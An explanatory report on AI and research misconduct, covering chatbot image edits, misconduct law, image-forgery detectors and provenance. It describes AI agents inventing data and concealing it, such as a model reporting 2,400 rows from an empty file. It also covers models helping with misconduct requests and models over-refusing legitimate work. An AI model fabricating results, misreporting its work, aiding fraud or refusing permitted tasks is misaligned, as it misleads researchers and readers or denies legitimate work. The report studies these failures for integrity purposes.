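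To account for an edit made with a chatbot, a researcher would need the uploaded picture, the prompt and the result. These records could have supported the authors who said that moving a ruler had disordered its numbers in their *New England Journal of Medicine* photograph. A missing chat history is not automatically suspicious. Destroying records counts as evidence of misconduct if the institution proves that the researcher did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegation. A chat service's routine deletion of old conversations wouldn't meet that test. However, HHS lets institutions draw conclusions from missing records in other circumstances where appropriate.

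ORI recommends asking whether the mistake is scientifically plausible and whether the researcher's other papers have similar problems. It also suggests considering whether someone who readily admits a mistake tries to explain it and took reasonable steps to correct the data. Committees have some freedom here because the regulation doesn't define honest error. HHS proposed a definition in 2023 but dropped it after commenters said it didn't make the regulation clearer.

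### When an agent invents the data

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files, writing and running code, drawing charts and writing a report. The agent can add an invented result that nobody asked for, and the researcher may see only the finished report.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested how AI agents behave when they can't complete a task honestly. It used 33 scenarios, three for each of 11 traps, which included missing data, unavailable tools and gaps in a laboratory procedure. The correct response was to admit the problem. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the same basic tools and ran each model once on every scenario. They graded the 231 runs by hand, using checklists they had written in advance.

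They found outright misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%). Another 43 runs contained poor work that fell short of misconduct, so 34.2% of runs had problems. The models differed a lot, with Claude committing misconduct in one scenario and Kimi 2.5 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in 12.

In one missing-data scenario, Claude had to analyse sensor readings from a file that contained nine column headings and no data. It reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave figures for vibration and temperature, named four machines that weren't in the file and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. Someone who read only the report would have had no reason to suspect that the file was empty.

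The original instructions forbade the agents to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. To see how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues ran the missing-data scenarios three times with those instructions and three times without them:

| Outcome | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the task with invented data | 36 of 63 runs (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
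| Agent did not disclose the invention | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

Removing the pressure from the prompt made the agents much more open about inventing data but hardly reduced how often they did it. A researcher can't prevent this just by writing a more relaxed prompt, though the prompt may determine whether the researcher finds out about the invented data.

Yang and colleagues write that every model invented data in all three missing-data scenarios, but their own table shows invented data in fewer than 60% of runs. They graded the runs themselves and didn't measure how often the graders agreed. They designed every task as a trap, so agents doing ordinary work would presumably invent results less often. Developers have also released newer models since the study. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can invent a result when nobody has asked for a false one.

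An AI agent can't be guilty of misconduct. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that agents don't qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. The scientists who use them must oversee them carefully, disclose what they contributed and answer questions about the work. Under the National Science Foundation's definition, which Ohio State University quotes in its guidelines, a person can commit misconduct through an AI tool.

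But a researcher can be responsible for a result without having a guilty state of mind. If an agent invents a chart and the researcher did not know this could happen, the paper contains made-up data and nobody has committed misconduct. This gap in the existing definition is the best argument for a flat rule. I think the gap is tolerable in most cases, since the journal can still retract the paper and the university can still require training. After a first incident, the researcher also knows the risk and would find it much harder to plead ignorance.

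If a researcher reads in the agent's report that the data are synthetic and publishes the chart as real, the fabrication is knowing. The original data file is much better evidence that a chart is genuine than the agent's records, which may be unreliable. In one scenario, Kimi filled gaps in a laboratory procedure with invented details and attributed them to a "literature correlation" step.

### A forged blot

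Suppose a referee asks a researcher with NIH funding for a western blot that the laboratory never made. The researcher asks an image generator for five lanes with a faint third band, puts the image in the paper and describes it as the result of an experiment. The laboratory has no record of buying the antibody, and the prompt is still in the researcher's account.

This is fabrication, and it departs significantly from accepted practice because no field accepts invented experiments. The prompt shows that the researcher meant to produce a false blot, and the referee's request gave them a motive. The misconduct is therefore intentional and knowing. The researcher could not excuse it by showing that the experiment would probably have given the same result, or that they had never read the journal's AI policy.

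### A sharpened micrograph

Another author has a slightly blurred micrograph of treated cells and asks a chatbot to sharpen it. The paper reports that the treatment makes cells grow thin links to their neighbours. The sharpened picture contains two links that aren't in the raw image, but the author counted links in the raw images, so the reported numbers are correct. The journal forbids AI editing of micrographs. The author never read the policy and didn't mention the chatbot.

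Under a flat rule like Thorp's, this is misconduct. Under the federal rule, the published picture is inaccurate, so the committee has to consider falsification. The journal's ban is some evidence of a departure from accepted practice, though one journal's policy isn't conclusive. Even without the ban, adding structures to an image without disclosing it would probably be a significant departure.

The case depends on what the author knew. When asked, the author immediately provides the raw image and the chat history, which contains one request to sharpen the picture and does not mention links. The author thought the tool worked like the focus on a microscope. They should have read the policy and compared the two images, but ORI says that failing to take care is not reckless without a known risk. This is an honest error, and the journal should publish a correction with the raw image.

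Different facts would change that verdict. If the author had generated six versions and chosen the one with the most links, a committee could find intent. If a colleague had pointed out the extra links before submission and the author had ignored the warning, it could find recklessness. It might also find recklessness if the author had avoided reading the policy because they suspected it would describe this problem.

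### A chart that nobody checked

The last researcher asks an agent to chart patients' blood pressure over a year. The file for the final three months is empty, and the agent fills it with plausible readings. The chart shows a steady improvement, which becomes the paper's main finding. Neither the researcher nor the two co-authors open the data file or the agent's code. Months earlier, the researcher had complained in an email that the same agent made up values when files were missing.

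The readings are made up, and publishing them as measurements is a significant departure from accepted practice. Nobody meant to deceive readers, and there is no evidence that the researcher knew this particular chart was false. But the email proves that they knew of the risk in almost identical circumstances, and opening the file would have taken a minute. The researcher therefore committed reckless misconduct. The co-authors didn't know about the earlier problem and had no particular reason to doubt the chart, so there should be no finding against them.

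Without the email, the case is much harder to decide. Resnik and Hosseini's argument would probably still lead to a finding of recklessness, because the researcher used a tool with well-known faults and checked nothing. Under ORI's test, the committee would need other evidence that the researcher knew an agent might invent data, such as a training course or a warning the software displayed. If it found none, it should treat the fabrication as negligence and leave the journal to retract the paper.

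## Whether AI-made images can be detected or prevented

Journals can enforce a rule about AI images only if someone notices violations. Readers caught the best-known cases because the images contained glaring mistakes. But a careful author would remove such mistakes, and generated images contain few of the traces that exposed older fakes. Researchers have therefore tested whether experts and software can recognise AI images without obvious mistakes.

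### Tests of human experts

In 2024 Hartung and colleagues reported a test in which more than 800 people tried to tell real images of stained tissue from generated ones (*Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*). Experts did better than people without training, but they could not reliably identify the generated images. In 2025 Davydiuk and colleagues gave a similar warning about images of very small particles in *The rising danger of AI-generated images in nanomaterials science*.

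*Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, published in October 2026, includes the newest test of whether scientists can recognise AI-altered images. OpenAI's ChatGPT had altered western blots and photographs of mouse tumours to show a different result. The researchers mixed 52 of these forgeries with the 52 originals, which came from 16 published studies, and asked 24 scientists to judge which were genuine. All the scientists had PhDs and more than five years of research experience, and they regularly reviewed manuscripts containing similar images. They received no special training, because the team wanted to imitate ordinary peer review.

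The reviewers' mean accuracy was 50.5%, about what guessing would achieve. On average, they recognised 38.5% of the forgeries and 61.5% of the genuine images. They therefore called forged and genuine images fake at the same rate, 38.5%, so their judgments did not help to distinguish the two. The reviewers differed widely in the share of forgeries they caught (a standard deviation of 18.9 percentage points) but much less in overall accuracy (6.9 points), which suggests that some were more suspicious than others without being better judges.

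The team threw away the AI tool's failed attempts and tested only convincing forgeries, so the experiment doesn't show how often an attempt at forgery would succeed. It also covered just two kinds of image. Unlike the scientists in the experiment, real peer reviewers can compare a figure with the rest of the paper, but editors don't usually ask them whether a figure is fake.

### Three commercial detectors

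The same team tested the images on three commercial AI-image detectors, which estimate the probability that an image came from a generative model. The team chose detectors that anyone can easily use, although all three were designed mainly for everyday pictures. It compared them using a standard measure called the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen forgery gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine image. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

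Suppose a detector gives three forgeries scores of 90, 60 and 40, and three genuine images scores of 70, 30 and 20. There are nine ways to pair a forgery with a genuine image. The forgery has the higher score in seven of them, because 90 beats all three genuine scores while 60 and 40 each beat two. The AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

This is almost the same as the best result in the study. The detector AI or Not had an AUC of 0.790, Is It AI had 0.733, and Illuminarty had 0.485, which is no better than guessing. These numbers are uncertain because there were so few images. The 95% confidence interval for AI or Not runs from 0.695 to 0.885, and the difference between the top two detectors was not statistically significant.

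How often a detector is right depends on the score above which an editor treats an image as suspicious, so an AUC of 0.790 doesn't mean that the detector is right 79% of the time. In the small example, a cut-off of 80 catches one of the three forgeries and flags no genuine images, while a cut-off of 35 catches all three forgeries but also flags one of the three genuine images. The researchers found no cut-off that would make any of the three detectors dependable enough for routine use. They also warned that companies can change these products without notice, so the results may not hold for long.

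### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

In *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a far larger collection, with 72,965 real figures from papers and 150,807 synthetic ones from two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5. The collection contains diagrams as well as experimental figures, and many of the papers are about AI, so it provides less evidence about blots and micrographs than its size suggests.

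Hu and colleagues first tried nine detectors that had not been trained on scientific figures. LGrad had the highest average accuracy, 53.68%, but this overstates its performance, because it recognised 98.89% of the real figures and only 8.48% of the synthetic ones. For most of the other detectors, the average appears to count the two generators separately, and on that basis LGrad would have scored about 39%. The detectors labelled nearly every figure as real, and none caught more than 15.26% of the synthetic ones.

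The detectors performed much better after training on scientific figures. The best one, Effort, reached an average accuracy of 95.58% after training on figures from both generators. But the detectors did much worse when they were trained on one generator's figures and tested on the other's. The table shows the average share of synthetic figures that the nine detectors recognised.

| Generator used for training | Nano Banana figures recognised | GPT figures recognised |
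|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 83.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT | 26.1% | 87.5% |

The detector Effort recognised 97.57% of Nano Banana figures but 28.40% of GPT figures. The detectors had apparently learned the quirks of one generator rather than features common to AI images. This is a serious weakness because companies release new generators every few months, so a journal's detector would always be trained on older ones.

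Light JPEG compression also reduced Effort's accuracy, from 95.58% to 71.60%. Bik said in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026) that by the time a paper appears, its images have lost much of the "pixel-level detail that the camera once had". Readers who check published papers therefore have less to work with than the journal had at submission.

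### A high score that hides a failure

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, used 25 generators and a wider range of images, including micrographs, stained tissue and medical scans. The collection contains 8,210 AI-made or AI-altered images and 1,795 real ones, so about 82% are fake. The detector with the highest accuracy, AIDE, was right 79.54% of the time. A program that called every image fake would do slightly better.

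Zhang and colleagues also report a measure called macro-F1, which gives genuine and fake images equal weight. AIDE scored 44.74 out of 100, about what a program that always answered "fake" would get. DDA scored highest, at 67.07, with an accuracy of 74.19%.

AIDE was also one of the nine detectors that Hu and colleagues tested, and it labeled about 85% of the synthetic figures as real. An editor who bought such a detector could not predict whether it would miss synthetic images or flag real ones when used on a new kind of image.

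Some of the other results in *AEGIS* are just as discouraging:

- Averaged across the models tested, accuracy was below 50% for images from 11 of the 25 generators, and below 30% for four of them.
- Small edits inside a genuine image were harder to recognise than images that AI had made from scratch.
- When detectors tried to mark the altered region, the best one's marks overlapped the true region by only 30.09% on average.

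The difficulty of detecting small edits matters most for misconduct, because a forger may need to change only one band on a real blot. A few general-purpose chatbots classified images as genuine, partly fake or wholly fake more accurately than the human participants, but most did worse. GPT-4.1 was right 66.34% of the time, compared with 44.20% for the human participants and 25.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

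### Western blots and false alarms

In *GAN-Blot*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly available detectors on 360 synthetic western blots from a generator they had built for research. They first checked by eye that the blots looked plausible. The best detector, again Effort, caught 18.89% of the synthetic blots but flagged a larger share, 34.44%, of a set of genuine laboratory blots. Three of the other detectors had almost no false alarms, but only because they classified virtually every blot as genuine.

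Detectors designed for blots did no better. Shao and colleagues tested one in all 120 of its official configurations. Its median balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on real and synthetic images, was 49.51%, and only four configurations exceeded 60%. They also sent a small sample of synthetic blots to Proofig and ImageTwin, commercial services that several publishers use for screening, and neither flagged any of them as AI-generated. The sample was too small to measure how often these services fail. But Bik, who uses both to find reused images, told Times Higher Education that they "have trouble" with AI images and sometimes flag genuine low-contrast pictures from older papers.

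Shao and colleagues also showed 75 of the synthetic blots to two molecular biologists and a computer-vision researcher who had served on misconduct committees. The three failed to identify 81.3% of the blots as synthetic, yet they considered only 56% plausible in both the bands and the background. They seem to have noticed oddities in many of the blots without taking them as proof of forgery. That caution is sensible, because real experiments also produce faint bands, blurred edges and unusually smooth backgrounds. Shao and colleagues argue that investigators should look for patterns that no real experiment could produce, which requires knowledge of the biology as well as the software.

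### Better tools for copied images

Software is much better at finding copies. In *Rescind*, Nandi and Natarajan (2026) built a collection of about 582,000 biomedical images, many with copied, spliced or missing parts. Generative models made some of the forgeries, but the main test used real duplications from published papers.

Their own detector, Integscan, did best on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.776 at recognising parts copied between images and 0.793 for parts copied within a single image, while the next-best detectors scored 0.438 and 0.569. However, the paper also contains much higher scores for what appears to be the same test, so other researchers should repeat the test before journals rely on Integscan.

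Nandi and Natarajan tested Integscan on unfamiliar kinds of image, but not on images from unfamiliar generators. On a 100-point measure of accuracy, it scored 78.92 after training on all four kinds of image in the collection. Without training on flow cytometry plots, which show the properties of individual cells as dots, it scored 63.40 on those plots. A journal that publishes an unusual kind of image could therefore get worse results than the main reported scores.

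Better duplicate detection still helps catch AI fraud, since people who generate images sometimes reuse them. But it may also lead dishonest authors to generate images instead of copying them, which is less likely to be caught.

### Three documented cases

Before building their collection, Zhang and colleagues searched Retraction Watch and PubPeer for real papers with AI-generated images and found three documented cases. Journals had retracted two, including the one with the notorious rat image, and readers were still discussing the third.

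Zhang and colleagues say the number is small because such images are so hard to detect and few cases can be attributed to AI with confidence, not because misuse is rare. This explanation is plausible, since human experts and detectors both perform poorly. But we would also expect about three cases if few authors had used AI in this way. A search for proven cases can't distinguish between the two explanations, and nobody can estimate the true rate without a detector whose error rates are known.

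The shortage of real cases is also a problem for the tests, because researchers have to make their own forgeries and usually keep only the convincing ones. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, discarded 29% of their AI images. Actual misconduct might be clumsier and easier to catch, or it might involve a skilled author who spends weeks on one figure.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms if forgeries are rare, and nobody knows the real rate of forgery.

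Suppose a journal receives 1,000 figures, 2% of them forged, and its detector catches 70% of the forgeries but wrongly flags 25% of the genuine images. A detector like the best one in the blot and tumour study could plausibly perform about this well.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Genuine | 245 | 735 | 980 |
| Total | 259 | 741 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the journal's 259 flagged figures would be forged, so about 19 in 20 flagged authors would have done nothing wrong.

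For a flag to be more likely right than wrong, the detector would have to raise fewer than 14 false alarms. That means wrongly flagging less than about 1.4% of the 980 genuine images while still catching 70% of the forgeries. None of the detectors in these tests has been shown to do this on images from an unfamiliar generator.

Adding a second detector would still leave many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, about 14% of the images that both flagged would be forged. In practice, their mistakes would probably be related, because a low-contrast blot that one detector misclassifies may well be misclassified by the other.

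The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) accounts for this weakness in its August 2026 guidance by telling institutions that they need evidence "beyond the use of AI detectors alone" to prove misconduct. In the example, a flag raises the probability of forgery from 2% to 5%, but a finding would require a probability above 50%.

A flag can still add weight to other evidence. Suppose a committee already puts the chance of forgery at 50%, based on a reader's complaint and gaps in the laboratory's records. A flag from the same detector would raise that to about 74%, as long as the detector wasn't just responding to the odd feature that had prompted the complaint. ORI sets no minimum reliability for detectors, so the committee would have to find out how often this one errs on similar images. According to Ankura, ORI says that committees must include people with relevant scientific expertise and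 may also benefit from an AI specialist when they use a detector.

Even a perfect detector would show only that the author had used AI, which would not settle a misconduct case. Gu, one of the researchers behind the 2022 forgery experiments, told Times Higher Education that an AI-generated illustration may be legitimate if the author discloses it, while a conventionally edited photograph can be seriously misleading. Many photographs are also only partly AI-generated, for instance when software fills in a small area of a real picture, so the question of whether such a picture "is AI" has no clear answer.

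Journals can ask questions without meeting ORI's standard of proof, so they could reasonably use detectors to decide which figures to examine. But they should respond to a flag by asking for files, not by making an accusation. *Guidance Needed for Using Artificial Intelligence to Screen Journal Submissions for Misconduct* (*Research Ethics*, 2025) warns that AI screening can increase the number of false allegations and advises careful review of every suspected case. In the example, an editor who reported every flag to the author's university would start 245 baseless inquiries to find 14 forgeries.

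### Raw images and instrument metadata

Journals could instead ask for evidence that an image is genuine. The researchers who ran the blot and tumour test want journals to require original, uncropped images at submission. That would mean a picture of the whole membrane for a western blot and a timestamped photograph for a tumour.

Requiring raw files has a big advantage over detection because it doesn't depend on which generator a dishonest author uses. An author who altered one band would have to supply a raw file that matches both the altered figure and the rest of the membrane. If the experiment was never done, the author would have to invent files that are consistent with one another and with the laboratory's purchasing records and access logs.

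Raw files can also be forged, and generative tools will make this easier. Requiring them would not stop a determined forger, but it would make forgery harder and mistakes more likely. It would also deter authors from casually "improving" a figure, since they would have to submit the original beside it.

The burden would fall mostly on honest laboratories. They would have to store large files for years, and some would lose them through staff turnover or a failed disk. A missing file should usually lead a journal to reject the figure, not to allege misconduct. Journals would also need people to compare the files, which is slow.

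A journal could reduce that work in two ways. It could use a detector to choose which raw files to examine. In the illustrative example, staff would then compare 259 figures instead of 1,000, but would never examine the six forgeries the detector missed. Or it could require raw files from everyone and examine a random sample. If it checked one paper in ten, an author who submitted five papers with forged figures would have about a 41% chance of having at least one checked. Random checks also cast suspicion on nobody, and they would eventually give journals an estimate of how common forgery is.

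The same researchers also want editorial staff to check each image's metadata and flag files that lack it. This check takes little effort, but it is weaker than comparing raw images. Metadata can be edited, and authors often lose it innocently when they assemble panels into a figure or export the figure in another format. Checking finished figures would therefore produce many false alarms. It makes more sense to check the raw file, where the instrument's information should survive.

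Their last proposal is that peer reviewers spend less time looking for strange pixels and more time checking the biology. A band might be at the wrong height for a protein of that size, or a tumour might have grown impossibly fast. Reviewers already know enough to notice such errors, but the proposal is untested, and the study's own reviewers, who had the same knowledge, did no better than chance when they looked at the images alone.

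### Signed provenance records and watermarks

Gu told Times Higher Education that editors should concentrate on "positive authentication and provenance", which means establishing where an image came from. A digital signature is one way to do this. When a microscope saves a picture, its software calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs the code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone has changed even one pixel, the code no longer matches. Editing programs can add their own signed entries, so a reader can see that the author cropped the picture and increased the contrast.

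A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, because it doesn't involve guessing from the image's appearance. It shows that a particular device saved the file and that nobody has changed it since. But it can't show that the experiment was honest, since a signed picture of untreated cells is still false evidence if the caption says they received a drug. A phone or microscope that adds AI detail before saving would also sign the altered picture, so the signed record would be most useful if it listed the processing the device had applied.

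Signed records would have to spread gradually. If journals required them tomorrow, laboratories with older instruments could not publish, and those in poorer countries would suffer most. For now, journals could accept a signature as one proof of an image's origin and ask other authors for ordinary raw files.

A watermark is a mark that the company running an image generator adds to every image the generator makes, either a visible logo or a hidden pattern that software can read. A watermark is good evidence that the generator produced the file, and false alarms should be rare if the pattern is distinctive. A visible watermark drew attention to the lithium-filter paper in the *Journal of Membrane Science*.

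A missing watermark is almost no evidence that an image is real, since many generators add none. Editors also cannot use a watermark to tell an invented micrograph from a real one that an author asked a chatbot to brighten. Watermarks would catch careless or honest authors more often than determined forgers. Editors could still use them to check whether authors had disclosed their use of AI correctly, which requires no judgement about misconduct.

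### Models that refuse to help

Companies could also train their models to refuse to make false research images. There is no good test yet of how often image generators refuse, although OpenAI's tool produced all 52 forgeries in the blot and tumour study. The closest evidence concerns written requests. In November 2026, Meguimtsop and Acuna tested eight language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,080 requests for help with research misconduct or other breaches of research ethics and 270 legitimate requests (*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do*).

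When the researchers asked the models whether a request involved misconduct, the models correctly identified 92% of the bad requests. But when the researchers simply made the same requests, the models refused only 58% of them, so they often helped with requests they could identify as misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of the requests it had identified as misconduct, while the older GPT-4o helped with 72.5%.

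Meguimtsop and Acuna then added instructions to every conversation. One version told the models to assess each request for misconduct before answering, and the other gave them ten principles of responsible research.

| Instructions | Misconduct requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 58% | 2% |
| Assess the request first | 87% | 6% |
| Principles of responsible research | 86% | 4% |

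This improvement is easy to make, and companies that sell AI tools to scientists have little excuse for not trying it. It is only a partial solution, because the models still helped with about one in seven of the bad requests, and some improved much less than others. The researchers asked the models to judge a request and to carry it out in separate conversations, so the results don't prove that a model detects the misconduct while it is helping.

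Refusals can also hinder legitimate research. When asked to judge requests, the models wrongly described about a quarter of the legitimate ones as misconduct. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, refused to reword 40 of the 200 requests the researchers gave it for a further experiment. Scientists who study fraud would often run into this problem.

Image requests are probably harder to judge than written ones. Scientists have good reasons to ask for a synthetic blot, such as teaching students or testing a detector, and a request to sharpen a micrograph sounds innocent even if the result will mislead readers. The generator has no information about where the image will be used. Refusals also depend on the company that runs the model. Shao and colleagues built their own generator of realistic blots, and no company controls whether a tool like that refuses requests. Refusals would therefore do most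 to stop impulsive misconduct by people who use popular chatbots, but do little against paper mills with their own software.

### Harsher penalties or proof of origin

Poor detection leads people to opposite conclusions about punishment. Some think penalties should be harsher because so few offenders will be caught. Tang proposes threatening authors with retraction and a report to their institution, partly to deter people whom editors cannot easily detect.

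If an author weighs the penalty by the chance of receiving it, a smaller chance requires a bigger penalty. If better fakes reduce the chance of being caught from 20% to 2%, the penalty would have to be ten times as heavy to deter misconduct equally well. That might be possible for a mild penalty, but a ten-year ban from research funding already comes close to ending a career, and universities cannot make it ten times worse.

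Harsher penalties also make mistakes more harmful. When 95% of a detector's flags are wrong, protecting the people it wrongly flags should be the priority. Readers mostly catch careless authors, who leave scrambled rulers or watermarks in their images, so skilled forgers would rarely face a severe penalty for using AI.

Others, including Gu and the researchers behind the blot and tumour test, respond to poor detection by proposing that authors prove where their images came from. The case for this approach is stronger because it makes forgery harder whether or not anyone can recognise the result, and a journal can apply it to everyone without suspecting anyone. But it should remain a condition of publication, not become a presumption of guilt. An author who can't produce a raw image may lose the figure or the paper, but a university still has to prove misconduct.
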